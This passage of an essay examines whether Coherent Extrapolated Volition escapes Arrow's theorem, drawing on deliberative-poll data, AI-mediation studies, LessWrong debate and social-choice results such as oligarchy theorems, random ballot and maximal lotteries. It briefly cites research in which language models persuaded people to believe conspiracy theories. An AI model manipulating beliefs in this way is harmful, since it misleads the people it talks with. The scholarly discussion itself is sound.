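The best evidence on that question comes from *deliberative polls*, which bring a random sample of people together for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in moderated small groups, and put questions to experts. They answer the same survey before and after. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses nine of these polls, covering 13 issues, to test whether discussion makes preferences more single-peaked.

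They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. For Ann, Ben and Cal, this share rose from two-thirds to 1 when Cal changed his mind. Two-thirds is the lowest possible share for strict rankings of three options, and the minimum falls to one-third for four options and two-fifteenths for five.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
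|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as electricity policy in Texas | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate, such as the goals of that policy | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Across all 13 issues, the average rise was 0.101, but agreement on first choices rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll, 103 of the 149 people with a clear favorite wanted wind or solar power at the start. Afterward, 115 preferred energy conservation, 65 preferred wind or solar, and 44 preferred one of the other two options. Agreement on a first choice fell, but the share of people whose rankings fit a single line rose from 0.405 to 0.556.

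List and colleagues suggest that discussion can lead people to agree on what the choice is about. Participants learn, for example, that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. Once they all see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, their rankings tend to fit the same line, whichever end they prefer. There is some evidence for this explanation. The share of participants whose rankings fit the same line rose by 0.147 among those who knew the most at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. In one poll, half the groups discussed local taxes first and the other half discussed an airport first. In each half, rankings of the tax options became more single-peaked mainly during the session on taxes.

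This is the kind of convergence that CEV would need, but the results are a long way from Black's condition. On the issues with five options, only about a third of participants fit a single line even after the weekend. The results for well-known issues are more worrying. On the British monarchy, the share of participants who fit a single line was 0.651 before the weekend and 0.647 after it, which is about as low as it can be with three options. (It is slightly below two-thirds because some people were indifferent between options.) List and colleagues expected little change on well-known issues because people would already have done much of their thinking. But they also expect the share to approach 1 with enough deliberation, and years of public argument about the monarchy had evidently not had that effect. Participants who ended up knowing the most did become more single-peaked on the well-known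 issues, by 0.081 on average, while the others became less so.

Some philosophers also suspect that agreeing on what a choice is about is more demanding than it sounds in a society with many different values. People have to settle on one dimension, place every option on it in the same order, and then judge the options by that dimension alone.

Later studies have mostly measured how far apart people are on a single policy. Such measurements are less relevant to Arrow's theorem, because a cycle needs at least three options, but they bear on the broader hope that discussion brings people together. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in two large online deliberative polls with control groups that only answered the surveys. An automated moderator ran the discussions.

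| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People in the control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Questions on which disagreement rose after deliberation | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |
| Questions on which disagreement rose in the control group | 2 of 71 | 1 of 44 |

Disagreement fell on most questions among people who took part in discussions, but it fell even more consistently in the control group, which had no discussion. Just answering a survey a second time seems to bring answers slightly closer together, so a study without a control group can mistake this for an effect of discussion. Discussion evidently did change people's minds, though not always toward agreement. It changed who agreed with whom, shifting people's positions relative to one another more than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

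AI mediators may produce more convergence. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. The system used group members' opinions to write statements that the whole group might accept, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that views also moved closer together in a demographically representative British sample, but only on certain topics. These results show what people can agree on with help from a machine designed to find common ground, and people might reach different conclusions if they reflected without it.

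Reflecting alone can even push people apart. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before a discussion in groups of three. Some watched an unrelated video, some wrote down their thoughts about a policy, and some talked it over with a chatbot that asked questions without taking sides. Those who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme members of a group narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. These results favor Yudkowsky's decision to have people grow up together in the extrapolation instead of reflecting in isolation.

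Who else takes part also matters. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux et al., 2026), participants in networks of 25 chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than all-human ones. These preliminary findings suggest that the amount of convergence depends partly on how the conversation is set up. The programmers of a CEV would have to make the same sort of choice.

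### From a weekend to idealized reflection

Political scientists have a concept close to an extrapolated preference. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define "full-consideration" attitudes as those a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Supporters of deliberation believe that it moves people toward these attitudes. Critics answer that small groups can also make their members' views more uniform or more extreme, or let some members dominate the rest. Convergence in a discussion group could therefore come from better thinking or from social pressure, and a survey taken at the end can't easily distinguish the two.

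A deliberative poll is a fair test of what happens when people learn some facts and listen to each other for a few days. CEV would also make people more like the people they wish they were and let these changes build up over many imagined years, and no experiment comes close to that. The polls do count against one simple argument for convergence, that people disagree mainly because they are uninformed. Participants' average scores on factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points, yet agreement on first choices fell on most issues. We can't tell from the polls whether the gains in single-peakedness would continue with more reflection, level off or reverse.

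### The debate on LessWrong

Critics of convergence on the forum asked what would happen in the long run, and a commenter named Marcello argued that you might be able to convince people of almost anything by choosing the right order for the arguments. If so, Ben and everyone else could each end up with any of several rankings, depending on the order in which the machine took them through the arguments. Some evidence points in this direction. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and others, in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 paper by Costello and others, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

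Yudkowsky's notion of "spread" provides an answer to Marcello. The machine could run the extrapolation many times, with the arguments in different orders, and give little weight to preferences that appear in only some of the runs. This would stop the programmers from choosing a conclusion by choosing the order of the arguments. But it doesn't restrict the profiles, because one person's preference can appear in every run and still conflict with other people's. And if the machine gave everyone the same arguments in the same order, it might produce agreement that a different order would have prevented.

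Phil Goetz thought that many conflicts would survive any amount of learning. He thought that opposing equal rights for women or wanting to persecute gay people, for example, is often a value in itself rather than a mistake that more information would correct. One commenter replied that much of this opposition depends on a belief about what God commands, so it should fade if the belief is false and extrapolation corrects it. That is plausible for people who would drop the value along with the belief, but Goetz's argument still applies to any who have absorbed the attitude so thoroughly that it no longer depends on the belief.

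Another commenter went further and claimed that no value would be common to everyone, because an intelligent, well-informed psychopath would still want different things. This is a good argument against expecting unanimity but a weaker one against the reply to Arrow, since Ann, Ben and Cal avoided a cycle without agreeing on a favorite, and elections avoid cycles even when voters hold almost every possible ranking.

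Values that depend on comparison with others are a more direct threat. Suppose each person mainly wants high status, and the futures differ in who has it:

| | Highest status | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| B | Ben | Ann | Cal |
| C | Cal | Ben | Ann |

Ann then ranks the futures A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cal ranks them C, A, B, which is the original cycle. All three agree on every fact and have the same kind of value, so more information wouldn't help. In the forum discussion, somebody quoted the economist David Friedman's reply that status isn't a fixed quantity, because people can each rank high by a different standard. A superintelligence might arrange futures in which that happens, and if everybody preferred one of those, the conflict over A, B and C would hardly matter. But people who cared about being first by a single shared standard would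 still be in conflict.

Mitchell Porter suggested in a comment on lukeprog's post that extrapolation could make such conflicts more common. He described human morality as a mixture of self-interest, sympathy and "plasticity", meaning that culture can shape what a person values. He argued that people who examine their values as individuals find reasons to abandon culturally acquired values that don't benefit them personally. He found it plausible that a greatly amplified version of one person would put self-preservation first and keep other people around mostly for its own enjoyment. He therefore thought an egalitarian CEV would get its equality from democratic culture or from the designers of the process.

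A defender can answer that Yudkowsky's proposal includes people's wish to be better, so somebody who wishes to be kinder would become kinder, and that it extrapolates people growing up together, which keeps culture in the process. This weakens Porter's prediction of universal selfishness, but the defender has conceded his point about culture. If people's values depend on the culture they grow up in, the extrapolated preferences depend on the culture the machine simulates. One shared culture might give people a common way of arranging the options, much as political parties do for voters, while another might give them a different arrangement or none.

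The evidence therefore doesn't support the reply's factual premise in the form the reply needs. It is reasonable to expect fewer cycles than random preferences would produce, and perhaps fewer still on questions that people haven't yet thought about much. But the evidence doesn't rule out extrapolated people ranking some three futures the way Ann, Ben and Cal do, and the results for several dimensions suggest that they could. Programmers who relied on the premise would have no rule for that case except to have the machine hold back.

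Designers could prepare for a majority cycle by having the machine follow the majority ranking whenever it is transitive and use a Borda count otherwise. This procedure works for every profile of preferences, respects unanimity, has no dictator and always gives a transitive ranking. By Arrow's theorem it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it does so only when at least one of the two profiles being compared contains a majority cycle. If extrapolated preferences converged as well as defenders of the proposal hope, the machine would never need the Borda count.

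## Asking for less than a complete ranking

A defender of CEV can deny the objection's fourth premise, that the procedure must produce a complete ranking of the futures. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that leaves some pairs of futures unranked, and a machine that takes no action when people's wishes conflict doesn't need a complete ranking. Yudkowsky intended from the start that the machine would often not intervene.

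### When the machine should hold back

The 2004 paper proposes that it should be easier to counter a shared wish than to create one. The machine should also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a specific future, and the more specific the future, the more agreement it should need. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks the machine should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

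If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the machine should not guess. A young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky writes that the attempt must then "fail visibly and safely".

By the end of the paper, Yudkowsky has demoted the rules about agreement to features of a nice place to live. He seems to keep the requirement to fail safely, since he later writes that the system should shut down in an orderly way if extrapolated people wouldn't want it to run. But that requirement covers confusion, and Ann, Ben and Cal aren't confused. They each have a clear and consistent ranking, but their rankings conflict, and he demoted the rules for handling conflict.

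In Arbital's later account of the idea, the machine should ignore any matter on which people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. For example, it would save everyone from a paperclip maximizer but would not choose their pizza toppings. If wishes failed to cohere on every matter, the programmers would probably have chosen a silly method of extrapolation and should rethink it. Arbital warns against doing this many times, because after a dozen attempts the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

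### The unanimity rule

The simplest procedure of this kind ranks one future at least as high as another only if every person does. It puts *x* above *y* when nobody would be worse off with *x* and somebody would be better off. For Ann, Ben and Cal, with the future D that is worth 0 to Ann and Cal and −9 to Ben, it gives these results:

| Pair | Ann | Ben | Cal | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | prefers A | prefers A | prefers A | A above D |
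| B and D | prefers B | prefers B | indifferent | B above D |
| C and D | indifferent | prefers C | prefers C | C above D |
| A and B | prefers A | prefers B | prefers A | unranked |
| B and C | prefers B | prefers B | prefers C | unranked |
| C and A | prefers A | prefers C | prefers C | unranked |

An unranked pair is different from a tie. Suppose all three people slightly prefer a new version of A to the original. If A and B were tied, the new version would have to rank above B. Under the unanimity rule it does not rank above B, because Ben still prefers B.

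The rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. It works for every combination of individual rankings. If everyone ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then everyone ranks *x* at least as high as *z*, so the group's ranking is transitive. The rule respects unanimous preferences by definition, and it compares two futures using only people's views of those two. There is no dictator, because Ann can't get A ranked above B while Ben objects. Arrow's proof fails at the step that shrinks a decisive group, because that step requires the rule to rank every pair.

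The unanimity rule gives up completeness, which is the easiest condition to doubt. Completeness is not an obvious requirement even for one person. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that of all the axioms of utility theory, it was "perhaps the most questionable". Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote him and add that the case for incomplete preferences is, if anything, stronger for groups.

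### Who can block a decision

Designers who give up completeness are still limited in how they can share power. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than completeness and the ban on dictators creates an *oligarchy*. This is a group (a dictator, if it has only one member) with two powers. When all its members strictly prefer *x* to *y*, the rule ranks *x* above *y*, whatever anyone else wants. If even one member strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the rule can't rank *y* at least as high as *x*.

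The proof starts with the smallest decisive group. Suppose Ann is the only member who prefers A to B, and the rule ranks B at least as high as A. Now suppose everyone's views of C change, but not how they rank A against B, so that Ann ranks C between A and B, the other members rank it below both, and everyone outside the group ranks it first. All the members prefer A to C, so A ranks above C overall. B still ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above C too. But only the other members prefer B to C, so they are decisive without Ann, and the original group wasn't the smallest. If several members share Ann's preference for A over B, the same argument applies to all of them together.

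Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power and ranking many pairs. A dictator ranks nearly every pair but represents nobody else, a small oligarchy ranks fewer pairs, and an oligarchy of everyone ranks the fewest. If the rule must also treat people alike and put *x* above *y* whenever somebody prefers *x* and nobody prefers *y*, only the unanimity rule remains.

Allan Gibbard had reached a similar result in 1969–70 in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, which he did not publish until decades later (Gibbard, 2014). He kept completeness but required transitivity only of strict preferences, not of ties. Every rule that meets this requirement and the rest of Arrow's conditions again produces an oligarchy, except that disagreement among its members now leads to a tie. Gibbard calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block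 its decisions. A small oligarchy is undemocratic, and if everybody belongs to it, decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy", as Duddy and Piggins quote him.

A machine that has to act faces much the same choice whether disagreement produces ties or gaps in the ranking. Weymark points out that when nobody is indifferent between any two options, an oligarchy leaves the same options undefeated either way. In the running example, the unanimity rule eliminates only D, so the machine still has to choose among A, B and C, which caused the original difficulty.

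### The power of the default

If the machine may change the world only when nobody objects, the outcome depends heavily on the default, meaning what happens if the machine does nothing. Suppose the default is A. Ben and Cal would both rather have C, but Ann objects, so A stays. If the default is B, Ben objects to any change, and if it is C, Cal does. Each of them can protect their favorite future only if it is the default. If the default is D, the machine may choose any of the other three, and the rule doesn't determine which.

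Unanimous agreement also becomes rarer as the population grows. If people's preferences were random and independent, three people would agree about a given pair of futures a quarter of the time, while 33 people would agree about one time in four billion. Real preferences are much more alike, but a single exception among billions is enough to block a change. Yudkowsky mentions aging as a background rule of the world that he would like to see reversed. Under the unanimity rule, one person who wanted everyone to go on aging could block this change.

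One forum commenter, who read CEV as requiring something close to unanimity, predicted that it would give people much better health, the option of not dying, tastier food and a house each, but that they would agree on little else. The commenter thought humanity could achieve nearly as much without building an AI to implement CEV. These things would still be an enormous improvement on the present, so a unanimity rule would be quite useful if everyone really did want them.

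Yudkowsky never asked for unanimity, and a defender might prefer a high threshold, such as 99%. But any threshold short of unanimity can bring cycles back. If 100 people rank 100 futures in the same circular order, each starting from a different future, then 99 of them prefer the first to the second, 99 prefer the second to the third, and so on until 99 prefer the last to the first. A high enough threshold prevents cycles when there are only a few options, but it has to get closer to 100% as the number of options grows. Counting the strength of people's wishes, as Yudkowsky wanted, would avoid Weymark's theorem, but it would require comparing different people's gains.

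Duddy and Piggins offer a weaker veto. Their *proportional rule* gives each comparison a degree between 0 and 1, roughly the share of people who prefer one option to the other, instead of ranking the pair or leaving it unranked. For Ann, Ben and Cal, "A is better than B" would be true to degree 2/3, and "A is better than D" would be fully true. Ben can keep the first degree below 1, but he can't reduce it to 0. Such preferences count as transitive under lenient definitions of transitivity for degrees, which allow everybody to have this weaker veto. Under some stricter definitions they don't, and each oligarch must have a full veto. The approach fits Yudkowsky's remark that the variables are quantitative, but it doesn't specify how the machine should act on a cycle in which all three degrees are 2/3.

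The power of the default was also why Yudkowsky demoted his rules. The default at the first step is whatever the programmers wrote, and he feared that humanity might never move far from it if changing it required broad agreement. He therefore wanted a strong enough majority of extrapolated wishes to be able to rewrite the procedure completely, without having to compromise. That reduces the programmers' power but removes the protection against cycles that a demanding rule would have given.

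### Leaving the choice to chance

Several people in the forum debate, including Alex Mennen, suggested letting the machine choose at random, which Arrow's definition of a rule excludes. The best-known method is *random ballot*, also called random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and carries out that person's first choice. For Ann, Ben and Cal, it gives each of A, B and C a probability of one third.

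In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) credits the method with a high degree of fairness. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, and D can never win, because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard proved in 1977 that methods of this type are the only ones that never reward anyone for misreporting their preferences and never choose an option when everybody prefers another. Preventing misreporting matters less for CEV, because people don't submit ballots.

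Random ballot also satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition adapted to probabilities. When only A and C are available, the chance of each depends only on how people rank those two. The economist Yves Sprumont notes that this condition and respect for unanimity essentially single out random dictatorship, a result he credits to McLennan. Pattanaik and Peleg, in *Distribution of power under stochastic social choice rules*, study similar conditions, including one that adding an option should not raise the chance of an existing one. Random ballot meets this too, since a new option can only take first places from the others.

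Random ballot therefore satisfies counterparts to much of Arrow's list, but it ignores everything below each person's first choice. Suppose a future F is worth 0.95 to each of the three people. F would beat A, B, or C in a head-to-head vote by two to one, and all three people would rather have it than a one-in-three chance of each. Random ballot never chooses F, because it is nobody's favorite. With billions of people, each of whom might have a slightly different ideal future, such compromises would almost always lose.

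*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) distinguishes two standards of efficiency for lotteries. A lottery meets the weaker standard if, whatever result it produces, no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. The stronger standard compares whole lotteries before the draw, and a lottery that meets only the weaker one can "leave welfare on the table".

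Randomness does protect minorities. If two people prefer *a* and one prefers *b*, majority voting never satisfies the third person, while random ballot does so a third of the time. But Brandt calculates that each person's average chance of being satisfied falls from 2/3 to 5/9. Random ballot may also choose an option that a majority strongly opposes. That could be acceptable for a series of small decisions, where luck tends to even out, but CEV might make only one decision.

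The most serious danger comes from people who want to harm others. Arbital discusses it in a 2023 note on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates bargain over what to do and a randomly chosen delegate decides if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who wants to make others suffer. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing, so they would have reason to agree if the 1% demanded all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepts this as more than enough reason not to bargain with a random draw as the fallback.

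Cederborg's post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern her. This would restore part of the veto. Ann could resist a stranger's wish to hurt her, but could not block every change in the world.

Arbital uses chance more modestly. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for one they both like. If there isn't one, you flip a coin to decide which of them gets a kind they like, and choose one the other doesn't much mind. The coin settles only disagreements in which neither person has much to lose. It wouldn't settle the choice among A, B and C with so little loss, since each is somebody's last choice.

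### Living with cycles

The 2013 post rejected intransitive group preferences because it treated an agent with circular preferences as an existential risk. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt show that cycles are less of an obstacle if the machine can choose lotteries as well as single futures. Arrow had suggested in 1951 that probabilities might offer a way out of his paradox.

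They assume that a person prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the option she likes better. The group prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* when a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer the result of *p* to that of *q* than the reverse (Brandt 2026, *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*). When the futures being compared are certain, this rule is majority voting and can produce cycles.

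There is still always at least one lottery that nothing beats, known as a *maximal lottery*. For Ann, Ben and Cal, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the three futures. Each majority in the cycle has the same size, so we can count a win as 1 and a loss as −1:

- Against A, the lottery scores *c* − *b*, because C beats A and B loses to it.
- Against B, it scores *a* − *c*.
- Against C, it scores *b* − *a*.

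No future beats the lottery if none of these scores is negative. They add up to zero, so all three must be zero, and *a*, *b* and *c* must each be one third.

This is the same answer as random ballot gives, but the two methods often differ. Brandt's 2017 survey works out both for the other two profiles in this table:

| Rankings | Random ballot | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| One A, B, C; one B, C, A; one C, A, B | one third each | one third each |
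| Two A, B, C; two B, C, A; one C, A, B | A 2/5, B 2/5, C 1/5 | A 3/5, B 1/5, C 1/5 |
| Three A, B, C; two B, C, A | A 3/5, B 2/5 | A for certain |

The maximal lottery uses the whole ranking, and when one future beats every other, it chooses that future with certainty. It would therefore choose the compromise F. Adding D changes nothing, since D loses to each of the others. Adding near-copies of a future can change the winner of a Borda count, but the maximal lottery resists this manipulation.

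Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only way of comparing lotteries that treats people alike and meets their versions of the Pareto condition and independence, provided there are at least five options and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences. They call it pairwise utilitarianism because it forms the group's preferences by adding up numbers that represent each person's comparisons of pairs.

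They answer the worry about money pumps by noting that the swindler offers only a few options at a time. A machine that could choose among all the lotteries from the beginning would take the equal lottery and would not trade it for any later offer. This works only until the draw. If the lottery produces C, a majority will again prefer B, so the designers have to make the result binding. The designers could avoid the draw if the futures were divisible. Brandl and Brandt's method also covers dividing budgets and time, and a machine might give each future a third of the available galaxies. That would satisfy people who care mainly about how they live, but not someone who objects to one of the futures existing anywhere.

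A more serious problem is that their theorem excludes strength of preference. Ben's utilities are 1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for A, so he would give up C for a gamble between B and A only if his chance of B were above 90%. The theorem treats him as willing to gamble at any chance above 50%. If the chance of B were 60%, the machine would count Ben in favor of a gamble that he would strongly oppose. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of people with a strong preference might outweigh 60% with a mild one, but the theorem rules this out.

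The assumption can even give one person circular preferences among lotteries. Suppose she ranks four options, from best to worst, as *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. She prefers *c* for certain to a lottery with a 2/5 chance of *a* and a 3/5 chance of *d*. She prefers that lottery to a second one with a 3/5 chance of *b* and a 2/5 chance of *d*, but she prefers the second lottery to *c*. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and cite experiments that found them in real people. A defender of CEV who wants extrapolated people to be consistent in the ordinary sense can't use the theorem.

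### Settling for one good future

The machine ultimately needs a choice rather than a ranking. Gibbard traces Arrow's result mainly to two requirements. One is that the choice shouldn't depend on what people think of unavailable options. The other, which he calls *fixity*, is that the choice should follow a group preference that stays the same whatever is available. He argues that Arrow's case for the first undermines any reason for the second. In the last profile in the table, a Borda count over only the available futures chooses B when all three are available and A when C is not. This method meets the first requirement because it ignores opinions about unavailable futures, but it violates fixity because no single group ranking could give both choices.

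In a 2016 LessWrong discussion, one participant asked how CEV could avoid the arbitrary extra assumptions that any method of combining preferences seems to need. Another replied that the problem is irrelevant to CEV, which only has to reach one of the many good worlds. If accident moved humanity from one good world to another, they added, nobody would have much to complain about. This participant quoted Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, where he allows that different starting definitions might lead to different outcomes, each best by its own standard, and accepts this "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live".

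This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many possible procedures. If every reasonable procedure led to a wonderful future, choosing among them arbitrarily would do little harm. But the first participant replied that nothing guarantees a good result, since combining two moral outlooks might produce an immoral one.

The reply is right about some procedures. Suppose Ann would accept harsh punishments if courts almost never convicted innocent people, and Ben would accept a low standard of proof if punishments were mild. A procedure that took the punishments from Ann and the standard of proof from Ben would punish people harshly on weak evidence, which both would reject. Comparing whole futures and respecting unanimous preferences prevents this failure, because the machine can't choose a future when everyone prefers an available alternative. But it doesn't ensure that the chosen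 future is good. All three people prefer A to D, but A is still the worst of the original three futures for Ben, and calling it one of the good worlds would require a standard he might not share.

The first participant also asked why, if any nice place would do, the programmers shouldn't aim for whichever one was safest to reach. Yudkowsky's paper suggests an answer. He thought programmers had no special moral authority and didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and picking a nice place on humanity's behalf would give them that larger vote.
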